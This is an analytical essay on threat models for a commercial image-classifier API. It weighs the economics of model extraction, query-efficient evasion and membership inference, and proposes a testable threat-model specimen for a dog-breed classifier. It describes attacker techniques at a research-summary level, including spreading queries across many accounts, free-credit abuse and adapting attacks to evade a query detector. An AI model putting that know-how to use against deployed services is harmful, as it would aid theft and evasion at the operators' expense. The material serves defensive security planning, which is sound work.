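The paper does not test an adversary with many accounts. The server adds up costs per customer, so each new account starts again with an easy puzzle. The paper responds that every account still has to solve its own puzzles, and that the server could set the difficulty from each query's own cost instead of the customer's running total. Splitting the queries among accounts would then save no work. The paper leaves building and testing that version to future work.

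## When extraction costs more than the copy is worth

A limit that only slows an adversary down may still protect the classifier, if it makes copying more expensive than getting a similar model honestly. The argument has four premises:

1. A useful copy takes at least n queries.
2. Each query has a price that the adversary can't avoid.
3. A copy is worth no more than the cheapest honest way to get an equally good model.
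4. The adversary only wants to save money.

If all four premises are true, and n queries cost more than the honest model, no sensible adversary will copy the classifier. The argument is valid, but whether its premises hold depends on the adversary, and above all on the cost of labeling an image.

### The cost inequality

Shafran and colleagues turn the argument into an inequality. They count an attack as a success if the copy is as accurate as the target and costs less than the target did to develop. Development has three main costs, which are collecting images, labelling them and training the network. The inequality covers the first two, and extraction pays only if

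nₐ(pₐ + cₐ) < n(p + c)

On the right, n is the number of images the company used, p is the price of a label and c is the cost of collecting an image. The left side uses the adversary's figures for the same three quantities. The adversary gets its labels from the API, so pₐ is the price of a query.

They apply this to CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 pictures in all. Collecting the images costs practically nothing, because anyone can take pictures of cats and trucks from the web. Labelling all 60,000 at Amazon's price of $0.04 each costs $2,400. A data-free attack with 20 million queries also has no collection costs, so it pays only if

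20,000,000 × pₐ < $2,400

which means a query has to cost less than $0.00012, or 12 cents per 1,000. An adversary who needs only 3,000 relevant images, by contrast, could pay up to $0.80 a query and still break even.

The $0.80 figure is much too high. In the same study, even a copy made with 5,000 of the training images was far less accurate than the target, so one made with 3,000 isn't worth the full $2,400. The adversary could also pay people $120 to label those 3,000 images, or four cents each. Copies trained on true labels were just as accurate in that study, so a query is worth at most four cents.

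This simplifies the inequality for any adversary who already has relevant images. The number of images and the cost of collecting them are the same whether the labels come from the API or from people, so they cancel, leaving

pₐ < p

At the running example's price of $1 per 1,000 queries, a query costs one-fortieth as much as a four-cent label, with or without a quota.

### The running example in dollars

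The hypothetical company trained its classifier on 60,000 labelled images. The table compares what an adversary would pay for queries with the cost of labelling data to train a model without copying. It assumes that images are free to collect. The $5 label price is for work that needs a specialist, such as a pathologist.

| Attack | Price of a label | Cost of the queries | Cost of honest labels | Does extraction pay? |
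|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 relevant images | $0.04 | $30 | $1,200 for the same images | Yes |
| Data-free, 20 million queries | $0.04 | $20,000 | $2,400 for the whole set | No |
| Data-free, 20 million queries | $5 | $20,000 | $300,000 for the whole set | Yes, if the attack works |
| Weight recovery, 5.3 billion queries | $0.04 | $5.3 million | $2,400 for the whole set | No |

The data-free attack on a specialist classifier looks profitable in the table, but the figure of 20 million queries comes from an attack on CIFAR-10, and the data-free attack on birds and flowers described earlier failed almost completely. The company may well be safe from this attack because it is hard to carry out, even though the price of the queries wouldn't deter an attacker.

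The $5.3 million estimate for weight recovery is for a digit classifier with 13,546 weights. A ResNet-18 has more than 800 times as many, so the estimate is far too low for the company's network. Even at $5 a label, labeling a training set legitimately would be cheaper than $5.3 million by a factor of almost 18.

Specialist images are rarely free to collect, either. Suppose a tissue slide costs $10 to obtain and $5 to label. An honest rival then pays $450,000 for 30,000 labelled slides, while an adversary pays $300,000 for the slides and $30 for the queries. Extraction saves a third of the cost, compared with more than 97% for the dog photographs. But the adversary has a much stronger reason to attempt it, because the saving is about $150,000 instead of $1,170.

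### A minimum number of queries

The argument that extraction costs more than the copy is worth depends on knowing the minimum number of queries needed to make a useful copy. Neither published attacks nor learning theory can establish that minimum for a deep network, so the company can only assume that future attacks won't need far fewer queries than present ones.

Dismissing extraction as uneconomic is reasonable where the margin is large. Recovering the weights of even the small digit classifier costs about 2,200 times as much as labelling the company's 60,000 images at four cents each, so researchers would have to improve the attack enormously before it paid. The margin for data-free attacks is far smaller. The 20-million-query attack costs about eight times as much as the labels, and the later label-only attack, with 8 million queries, costs a little over three times as much. If someone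 cut those 8 million queries by 75.7%, the largest saving that *CaBaGE* reported over earlier methods, the attack would cost about $1,900, less than the $2,400 for the labels. These savings may not combine fully, but a company that writes "data-free extraction is uneconomic" in its threat model is relying on a margin that a single new paper could remove.

If an attacker has relevant images, query fees are too low to make extraction unprofitable. About a dollar's worth of queries was enough to make a reasonably good copy of Microsoft's facial-expression service.

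### The price of a query

The company's price of $1 per 1,000 images is close to what large providers charge for general image labels. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, Amazon charges $1 per 1,000 for the first million images a month, and the price drops in stages to $0.25 per 1,000 above 35 million. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed the first 1,000 images a month as free, then $1.50 per 1,000, and $1 per 1,000 above five million. In an example in Oracle's *AI Vision Pricing*, a customer pays $250 to classify a million images, or $0.25 per 1,000.

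The table shows what two attacks would cost at these prices if one account made all the queries in a single month. The last row is the break-even price for the data-free attack on CIFAR-10.

| Service | Price per 1,000 images | 30,000 queries | 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | $1.00 | $30 | $20,000 |
| Amazon Rekognition | $1.00, falling to $0.25 | $30 | $13,200 |
| Google Cloud Vision | $1.50, falling to $1.00 | $43.50 | $22,500 |
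| Oracle Vision | $0.25 | $7.50 | $5,000 |
| Break-even price | $0.12 | $3.60 | $2,400 |

Even the lowest price is about twice the break-even price, so on this evidence the data-free attack is uneconomic at all these providers. But labelling relevant images through the API is cheap at all of them. To make a query cost as much as a four-cent label, a company would have to charge $40 per 1,000 queries, nearly 27 times Google's price, which would probably drive away honest customers before adversaries.

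These are list prices, and an adversary may not have to pay them. Since July 2025, new AWS customers have been able to get up to $200 in credits to spend on Rekognition. If the company in the running example offered the same credits, a data-free attack spread over 200 new accounts would use $100 of credit on each and cost the adversary nothing. Opening 200 accounts takes some effort and probably some fraud, but the campaigns against language models showed that neither is much of an obstacle to a determined adversary. A company that relies on price to deter extraction should work out how much extraction its own free trial would cover.

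Some adversaries also collect training data in the course of ordinary business. For example, a photo agency might pay to classify 100,000 dog pictures a month for its own catalogue. If it keeps the predictions, it has a large labelled dataset by the end of the month at no extra cost, and its traffic looks legitimate because it is. The agency becomes an adversary only when it trains a copy of the classifier on those predictions, which it does on its own machines. The terms of service can forbid this training, but prices and quotas can't prevent it.

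### Buying predictions instead

The cheapest honest option may be to keep paying the company. A copy saves money only on images the adversary would otherwise send to the API, and running the copy also costs money. Amazon's service for custom models costs $4 an hour to run, and in an AWS example it takes about 44 hours to process 440,000 images. That comes to 40 cents per 1,000 images, so a copy hosted there would save 60 cents per 1,000 compared with the company's API.

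An adversary who spends $30 on queries therefore has to classify 50,000 more images before the copy pays for itself. The photo agency would reach that number in 15 days, but a kennel that checks 20 photographs a month would need more than 200 years. The data-free attack costs $20,000, and even the agency would need almost 28 years to recover that. An adversary with its own graphics card could run the copy for less, but that wouldn't help the kennel much.

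Most customers have no financial reason to copy the classifier, whatever its quota. This economic argument works badly for heavy users and for anyone who wants to sell competing predictions. These are also the adversaries most likely to have thousands of relevant images.

### What labels cost now

The price of four cents per label comes from a price list for Amazon's labelling service that Shafran and colleagues consulted in 2024. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for the service on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Many of the service's labels came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where more than 500,000 people did small tasks for small payments. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*.

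AWS's old prices still give an idea of what human labels cost. *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* listed $0.012 to $1.20 for one worker to classify one image, and customers were expected to pay more for harder tasks. Having people check a classifier's predictions added a fee on top of the workers' pay, which *Amazon Augmented AI* lists as $0.03 an image for the first 100,000 images a month. Amazon recommended using several workers per item because one person's answer is often wrong. With three workers at $0.012 each, a reviewed image cost $0.066 including the fee, or $1,980 for 30,000 images.

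A newcomer who wants human labels today has to hire staff or find another vendor. If the new price is higher than four cents, a copy of the company's classifier has become more valuable.

But general multimodal models, which take pictures and text together, could lower the price of labels. *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI systems are taking over simple data tasks that crowd workers used to do. A model that can recognise a husky can label the adversary's photographs without the company's help. If labelling costs a tenth of a cent per image, 30,000 labels cost $30, the same as the queries, so the adversary saves nothing by copying the company's classifier, and at any lower price extraction loses money.

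This would make the economic argument hold in the case where it now fails most clearly. But if a general model labels dogs accurately and cheaply, honest customers can use it too, and the company may struggle to sell its classifier. General models are less likely to help with hairline cracks in turbine blades or rare tissue slides. Shafran and colleagues make an exception for medical data for a similar reason, since an API may be an adversary's cheapest source of labels.

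There may also be no honest route. A hospital might refuse to share its slides at any price, or the company might have collected its images at an event that won't happen again. In those cases "the cheapest honest way" has no price, so it can't be used to set an upper limit on the value of a copy.

### Computing and labour

The inequality leaves out the cost of training, which matters very little. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Canvas pricing* estimates that training a custom model on 640 by 480 pixel images costs $2.33 for 10,000 images and $5.19 for 50,000. Amazon's other service for custom image models charges $1 an hour for training, and AWS has found that 90% of models need less than 24 hours. An honest rival also has to train a network, so most of this cost appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels.

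Labour is more expensive. At $100 an hour, the $1,170 that an adversary saves on 30,000 dog photographs would pay for less than 12 hours of an engineer's time. But an honest rival also has to pay for labour, because someone must write instructions for the labellers, check their work and settle disagreements. An adversary only needs a short program that sends images to the API and stores the answers. The training code is the same for both. Adversaries can also use ready-made tools such as MEBench, a test platform that Liang and colleagues released as open source, with four kinds of attack and 11 models to use as copies.

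Labour adds much more to the cost of the other attacks. A data-free attack requires someone to open and run 200 accounts, and weight recovery requires someone to adapt research code to a network it has never worked on. Neither attack made financial sense against the dog classifier even before labour costs.

### Motives other than saving money

Some adversaries want a copy so they can practise fooling the original. An image that evades a filter for banned pictures could be worth far more than a set of labels, and no legitimate vendor sells a model with the target's particular weaknesses.

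Cheap copies seem to be rather poor for finding a target's weaknesses. Liang and colleagues measured adversarial fidelity, the share of images altered to fool a model that the copy and target still classify the same way. Their copy of Amazon's facial-expression service agreed with it on 63.5% of ordinary faces in one collection, but on only 22.8% of altered ones. Some ways of saving queries reduced agreement on altered faces further. When they added unlabelled photographs to the training data for a copy made with 2,048 queries, agreement on ordinary faces in another collection rose from 59.7% to 62.3%, while agreement on altered faces fell from 18.6% to 15.7%. They suggest that this method smooths out the boundaries between classes, which an adversary looking for weaknesses needs in detail.

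A copy that matches the original classifier on a fifth of altered images is still useful to an attacker who can try again. If attempts succeed independently, the attacker would need five altered images on average, which would cost half a cent to test.

An adversary can attack the target directly, often with fewer than 1,000 queries per image, which costs less than a dollar. A copy made with 12,000 queries costs at least as much as 12 direct attacks, so an adversary who wants to get a single image past the filter has little reason to make one. A copy becomes worthwhile for someone who has hundreds of images or would rather practise where the company can't see.

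Other customers may want to keep a service that is about to disappear. Microsoft will retire its general image-analysis API on 25 September 2028, after which calls to it will fail, according to Azure. A business that built a product around such an API might copy it to keep the product working, even if it was happy with the price. Legitimate replacements would usually be available, and Azure offers guidance on moving to them, but a replacement may behave differently enough to break the product.

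Some adversaries may extract a model even when the queries cost more than the copy is worth. Researchers have copied commercial image classifiers in order to publish the results. A competitor may want a product by next month, and a government agency may want to hide its need for the model. For adversaries like these, the cost of the queries matters only if it exceeds what they can spend.

### The risk of getting caught

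An adversary who sells predictions from a copy might face a lawsuit. If the chance of getting caught is r and the penalty is F, extraction pays only if

nₐ(pₐ + cₐ) + r · F < n(p + c)

A penalty deters extraction best when the adversary has little to gain. With 30,000 dog photographs, the adversary would save $1,170, so a $100,000 penalty would make the attack lose money on average if the chance of getting caught exceeded 1.2%. The same penalty wouldn't deter the data-free attack on the specialist classifier, assuming the attack works, because that adversary would save $280,000 and come out ahead even if it were certain to pay.

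The company also has to prove that the suspect model is a copy, which is hard because two dog classifiers ought to give similar answers. It can watermark its classifier by training it to give peculiar answers to a few secret images, then check whether the suspect gives the same ones. It can also use a fingerprint, which compares the models' natural behaviour. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) object in *CREDIT* that watermarks often make the model less accurate, that fingerprints require the owner to train many other models for comparison, and that neither approach has a rigorous limit on how often it gives the wrong verdict.

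*CREDIT* proposes a way to test whether a suspect model is a copy. The company adds random noise to its classifier's embeddings. To test a suspect, it runs a set of verification images through both models and estimates the mutual information between the two sets of embeddings, which measures how much one set reveals about the other. If the estimate is above a threshold, the company concludes that the suspect is a copy.

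The noise puts a ceiling on the mutual information between the defended classifier and any other model:

β = nΔ² / (2σ²)

In this formula n is the number of images, Δ is the furthest an embedding can move between neighbouring inputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Shen and colleagues set the threshold somewhat below this ceiling:

τ = β · [1 − ρ · exp(−Qβ / (η · d · |V|))]

Q is the number of queries the adversary could have made, d is the length of an embedding, |V| is the number of verification images, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. Suppose the ceiling is 2, both constants are 0.5, and the company uses 1,000 verification images and embeddings of 512 numbers. The threshold is about 1.21 for an adversary with 30,000 queries. It rises to almost 2 with a million queries, because a copy trained on more answers should resemble the target more closely.

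They then prove that the chance of missing a real copy is at most

exp(−2|V| · (I − τ)² / C²)

where I is the true mutual information for the copy and C is the most that a single verification image can change the estimate. A similar limit applies to accusing an innocent model. If nothing else in the formula changes, doubling the number of verification images turns a limit of 10% into 1%.

The proof covers errors in estimating the mutual information, but it helps only if real copies lie above the threshold and innocent models below it, which the formula for the threshold doesn't guarantee. Shen and colleagues define an innocent model as one trained from scratch on unrelated data. But the company's most likely opponent in court is a rival that also trained on dog photographs, so its embeddings will have much in common with the company's. That case is harder, and a false accusation would do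 the most damage there.

The test also needs the suspect's embeddings. A rival that sells only labels doesn't reveal them, so the company would probably need a court order, which would require other evidence. If the adversary uses the copy only inside its own business, the company may never learn that the copy exists. The noise also makes the classifier less useful to everyone else, and Shen and colleagues treat choosing its strength as a trade-off between accuracy and the ability to prove copying.

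Ownership tests are therefore most likely to deter an established competitor that sells its product openly in a country where the company can sue. They do very little to deter an anonymous adversary abroad, for whom F is close to zero.

### Whether the threat is exaggerated

Shafran and colleagues think that extraction often costs more than the copy is worth, because "the attacker bears comparable costs to the victim". They are right about adversaries without relevant images, who must either pay for images or make millions of queries. For a classifier of ordinary objects, either option costs more than it saves. They are also right that many papers describe extraction as cheap without comparing its cost with that of obtaining a classifier honestly.

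But their claim that the costs are comparable is too strong for an adversary who has the images. By their own figures, a label costs four cents, while Amazon and the running example charge a tenth of a cent per query, a fortieth of the price. They are right that the API isn't always the cheapest source of labels, and general multimodal models may make this true more often. A company shouldn't count on this, though, until it has checked that such a model can do its particular task.

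Liang and colleagues disagree and call popular commercial APIs highly vulnerable. Besides their own copies, they cite CloudLeak, an earlier attack on services from Microsoft, Clarifai and others. Its copies reached over 82% agreement and 70% accuracy on tasks including recognising traffic signs and flowers. These results and the $30 copy in *Knockoff Nets* are good evidence that a modest budget buys a model that behaves much like the original.

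The study by Liang and colleagues is weaker evidence that anyone would want the copied model. Their copies were between 49% and 77% accurate across tests on text and faces. The face collections they sent to the APIs also came with correct labels, which they used to measure accuracy. An adversary with the same collections, and permission to use them, could have trained on those labels without paying for any queries.

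Copying a dog-breed classifier probably costs less than the copy is worth, because photographs of dogs are everywhere and queries cost almost nothing. Copying a classifier of rare tissue slides probably costs more than the copy is worth, as long as the slides stay rare. The published record doesn't show how often real thieves try, because it comes from researchers who copy commercial classifiers and write papers about it, while thieves have every reason to keep quiet.

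## Writing the threat model so that it can be tested

A threat model is useful only if a test could show it to be wrong. "Attackers have limited black-box access" is too vague to test. Suppose two engineers at the dog-breed company each try. One sends 100,000 computer-generated images from a single account, uses only the labels, gets a useless copy and reports that the classifier is safe. The other sends 30,000 dog photographs, uses both the labels and the scores, and in under an hour collects all the answers needed for a good copy. Both had limited black-box access, but their reports disagree because they tested different adversaries, and the company never wrote down which one it meant.

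A few more sentences can fix this. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) study label-only evasion by an adversary who wants the classifier to give an image a particular wrong label. The adversary may change each pixel value by at most a stated amount, has at most Q queries, and starts with k images to which the classifier already gives that label. With 5,000 queries on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 40% of images when k was 1 and on 77% when k was 30, so two testers who agreed on everything except k could report very different results.

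### A specimen for the dog-breed classifier

The table gives a full statement for the running example, with invented terms as before. It adds one control, an identity check that each customer must pass before going beyond 5,000 queries. The company claims that no adversary who fits the description can copy the classifier or recover its weights.

| Clause | What the company states | Control | What would show it false |
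|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | A dog-breed classifier with 90% accuracy, every layer retrained on 60,000 labelled photographs | A comparison with public models before each release | A released layer identical to a public one |
| Goals covered | Training a copy, or recovering the weights | None; the company chooses | Harm from an attack with some other goal |
| Access | Any image the server can read, chosen after seeing earlier answers; each reply has three labels with whole percentages | A filter that removes everything else from the reply | A fourth label, a decimal place or a new field |
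| Knowledge | The architecture, resizing steps, class list and public starting model, plus unlimited dog photographs, but not the company's labels | Restricted access to the labels | The labels turning up outside the company |
| Exclusions | Entering the server, or reading weights, hidden activations or gradients | Permissions, logs, and no heatmaps or embeddings | An unexplained download of the weight file |
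| Query budget for copying | 5,000 queries before the identity check | A count across linked accounts | One person passing 5,000 unchecked |
| Query budget for weights | 2 million queries, from five accounts over four months | The monthly quota and account linking | One person holding a sixth account |
| Compute budget | $2,400 of rented computing, the price of labelling the training set | None | Evidence that a copy is worth more |
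| Counts as copied | 85% accuracy or 90% agreement on 2,000 secret test photographs | None; this is a definition | A model trained without the API that passes either line |
| Counts as recovered | Every layer's weights within 1% of the real ones, after rescaling | None; this is a definition | A useful copy that misses this standard |

The identity check won't stop a verified customer from copying the model, since $30 worth of queries is probably enough, but the company would know whom to sue. The copying claim therefore covers only adversaries who stay anonymous, and it is uncertain even for them. Raj and Varma's copies, made with the same number of queries, ranged from almost as accurate as the target to far worse, depending on the task. A copy of the dog-breed classifier could fall anywhere in that range, so the company has to measure how accurate one would be.

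A public model might already recognise dog breeds with 85% accuracy, in which case a copy that reaches the 85% line would not show that the API helped the attacker. Two good models also agree on most photographs even when neither was copied from the other. The company should therefore train a model on similar photographs with labels from another source, measure its accuracy and its agreement with the classifier, and set both lines clearly above the results.

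### Each goal needs its own budget

A budget of 5,000 queries may be too small for copying the classifier, but it is ample for evasion. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a study of defences for APIs that return scores, defines an evasion attack by the number of queries allowed and the maximum change to the image. Attacks also differ in whether the adversary wants a particular wrong label or will accept any wrong label.

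Recent attacks that count any wrong label as a success need very few queries. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach measured Square Attack, a 2020 random-search method that uses scores, in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026). The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only labels. The table compares the ImageNet results from both papers with older ones. Pixel changes are given as fractions of the full black-to-white range, and the recent medians count only successful attacks.

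| Attack | Answers used | Wrong label wanted | Largest pixel change | Median queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack on a convolutional network, Krone and colleagues | Scores | Any | 5% | 31 | 99.6% |
| Square Attack on a vision transformer, Krone and colleagues | Scores | Any | 5% | 102 | 99.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Labels | Any | 5% | 39 | 100% |
| Yuan and colleagues, k = 1 | Labels | Chosen | 20% | 645 | 40% |
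| History: 2018 attack | All scores | Chosen | 5% | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| History: 2018 attack | Labels | Chosen | 5% | 2.7 million | 90% |

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) repeats the usual view that attacks using scores need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. The median of 39 queries contradicts this for adversaries who will accept any wrong label. Removing the scores still seems to help against adversaries who want a particular label. Yuan and colleagues' attack failed on most images when it started from one picture, even though it was allowed to change each pixel value by up to a fifth of the full range, a change people would often notice.

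Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. One version of their attack needed about 20 queries on average and succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service. At the example price, that costs two cents an image, and an adversary could alter about 250 photographs before reaching the identity check.

Adversarial training is a better control against evasion. The classifier is trained on altered images so that it learns to label them correctly. Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded within 1,000 queries on about half of images against an ImageNet classifier trained this way, compared with more than 95% against an ordinary one. On the small images of CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the success rate of Yuan and colleagues' attack within 5,000 queries from 81% to under 6%.

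Krone and colleagues' attack succeeded on 18% of images against one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the same rate as a standard attack with full access to the weights. They tested only 100 images, but the result suggests that the remaining protection came from the training and that hiding the weights added little.

A company that cares about evasion should therefore write a separate claim for it, such as "an adversary with 1,000 queries can change the label of at most 10% of photographs, with pixel changes of up to 5%". The main control listed for this claim would be adversarial training, with the query limit as a minor addition.

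### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular image was in the training set. This rarely matters for dog photographs, but learning that a tissue slide was in a cancer classifier's training set could reveal that someone was a patient.

Training tends to push the boundaries between classes away from the training images, and many attacks exploit this. The adversary measures how much an image has to change before its label does, and guesses that images far from a boundary were in the training set. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz et al., 2026) reports that one recent label-only method needs about 10 to 50 queries per image, after the adversary has trained stand-in classifiers to learn what distances to expect. Even at 50 queries per image, a budget of 5,000 would cover 100 images.

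If the API explains its answers, one query per image can be enough to infer membership. When it returns a counterfactual (a similar image with a different label), the adversary can use the difference between the two images to roughly estimate the distance to the boundary, without having to search for it. In tests on tabular data and images, Hamdache and colleagues first used 30 to 100 queries to choose a cut-off distance, and then reached success rates of up to 0.95 with one query per target. Choosing the cut-off requires some images whose membership the adversary already knows, which an outsider may struggle to find.

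Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, think the danger is overstated. They argue that an attack should work on a competitive model that does about as well on new images as on its training images, and should make very few false accusations. They measure the second requirement with

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

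Here p is the share of candidate images that were in the training set, TPR is the share of those that the attack identifies, and FPR is the share of other images that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attack identifies 95% of training images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If one candidate in ten was in the training set, the precision is 68%, so about a third of the images the attack flags were not in the training set.

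Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of at least 95%, and conclude that existing attacks are weak privacy threats under realistic conditions. That is a good reason not to panic over a high success rate, but for a hospital, an attack that gives a 68% chance that someone was a patient could still do harm. A gossip or an insurer may not need the near-certainty of a 95% threshold.

A membership claim should therefore limit TPR at a low FPR. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) uses FPRs of 1% and 0.1%. The company could claim that an adversary identifies at most 1% of training images at an FPR of 0.1%. If one in ten candidate images were in the training set, an adversary at this limit would be correct in about 53% of its identifications.

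### Running the test

Testers can run most of the test on a private copy of the service with the same model, resizing and rounding. They can then send two million queries without paying or waiting for the quota to reset. They need the live service only to test the identity check and account linking.

The testers should use the strongest known attacks that fit the access clause, including label-only ones. Suya and colleagues advise running attacks until their success rate stops improving. In the specimen, testers would stop at that point or when they had spent the $2,400 compute budget. They should also combine methods. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* describes an "agile" adversary who starts with the attack that needs the fewest queries and tries more query-intensive ones on the images where it fails. In 2019 this adversary reached 94% success with an average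 of 13,219 queries on an API that returned only its top scores.

For copying, the testers repeat the attack with three amounts of relevant data:

- **None:** a program makes all the images, without a public image generator.
- **Some:** the testers start with 500 dog photographs and may use a generator to make more.
- **Much:** the testers hold 50,000 photographs, choose which ones to send, and can train on the rest without labels.

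They measure each copy's accuracy and agreement after 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 queries. They also measure the starting model before any queries, which shows how much of the result the API contributed. They plot accuracy and agreement against the number of queries in two graphs with three curves each. The copying claim is false if any curve reaches 85% accuracy or 90% agreement within 5,000 queries. The tests above 5,000 queries show how much margin the query budget leaves.

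With 2,000 test photographs, a measured accuracy near 85% is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way. A copy that scores 84% may have a true accuracy above the threshold, so the company should test it on more photographs before counting the copy as a failure.

The testers should then open five accounts and see whether the company links them. If it doesn't, one person can send 25,000 queries before any identity check, and the company has to read the graphs at 25,000 queries instead of 5,000. The testers should pool the answers from all five accounts, as a real group would. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) studied an evasion task in which each user had a small query allowance. With 500 queries each, 37 users who pooled what they learned could still beat users who attacked alone.

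The company should decide before the test what it will do about each result:

| Result | Change to make |
|---|---|
| A copy passes either line within 5,000 queries | Check identity earlier, or drop the copying claim |
| A copy passes a line between 5,000 and 20,000 queries | Move the check to a quarter of that number |
| The five accounts go unlinked | Raise the copying budget to 25,000 and read the graphs again |
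| The testers recover any layer's weights | Drop the weights claim until the company understands how |

The factor of four in the second row is a judgement. It matches the largest saving that *CaBaGE* reported, but a cautious company might want a larger factor. Even if only the testers with 50,000 photographs pass a line, the copying claim fails for dogs, because anyone can collect that many dog photographs. A company with tissue slides might be able to keep its claim if its knowledge clause can justify a limit on how many relevant images an attacker can collect.

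The weights test is harder to interpret. Published attacks limited to two million queries would almost certainly fail against a full-sized classifier, and the failure would show little about whether better attacks would succeed. The testers can learn more by attacking smaller versions of the network and plotting how the number of queries needed grows with network size.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

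A failed attack is good evidence for a defence only if the tester knew about it and tried to get around it. Real adversaries will try, and a defence often stops an attack only because its designers had that attack in mind.

Liu and colleagues tested their evasion attack against Blacklight, a detector that looks for groups of very similar queries. Blacklight caught almost every run of the older attacks they tried and more than three-quarters of the runs of their own. They then changed their attack to evade the detector, and Blacklight caught none of the runs. The share of images on which the attack succeeded within 100 queries rose from less than a quarter to more than 40%. A company that had tested only the older attacks would have concluded that the detector was nearly perfect.

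The testers should therefore know how the company rounds scores, links accounts and flags suspicious queries, even if it keeps these details from customers. They also need time to design an attack against these defenses. If the company can't give them that time, it should record that it tested only attacks that weren't adapted to these defenses, and treat a good result as provisional.

In the specimen, for example, the API rounds the probabilities it returns. An imitation attack that treats "100%, 0%, 0%" as exact may extract less information than one that treats each figure as a range. If the testers try only the first attack and it fails, they may conclude that rounding protects the classifier, when a small change to the attacker's training program would remove that protection.

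### When to reopen the statement

The test results apply to one model, one API and the attacks known at the time, so the company should date the statement and review it after any of the following events.

A new output field can change what an adversary can do, even if it helps users. Before adding counterfactuals, for example, the company would have to revise the access clause and repeat the copying test. If it makes a membership claim, it would also have to repeat the membership test, because one query might now reveal as much as 50 did before.

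**A price cut or a larger free trial** affects any claim that relies on cost. The specimen's copying claim hardly depends on price, since 5,000 queries cost $5, but a company that dismisses data-free copying as too expensive would need to recalculate the cost.

Attacks can improve quickly. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* estimated that the 2017 attack on Google Cloud Vision took about 20,000 queries for one image, and reported a new attack that needed about 500, a 40-fold drop in little more than a year. Someone at the company should therefore follow new papers and have the authority to order a new test.

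In March 2019, after Google had retrained its service, the altered photograph of skiers from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* no longer fooled it. Retraining can also make a classifier easier to copy, as Microsoft's update seems to have done. The company should repeat the copying test for every release and check that its developers did not leave a public model's layers unchanged to save time.

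If the company finds one person with six accounts, its query budget for weights is wrong. The company should work out how many queries that person made across all six accounts and read the graphs at that number before deciding whether the claim still holds.
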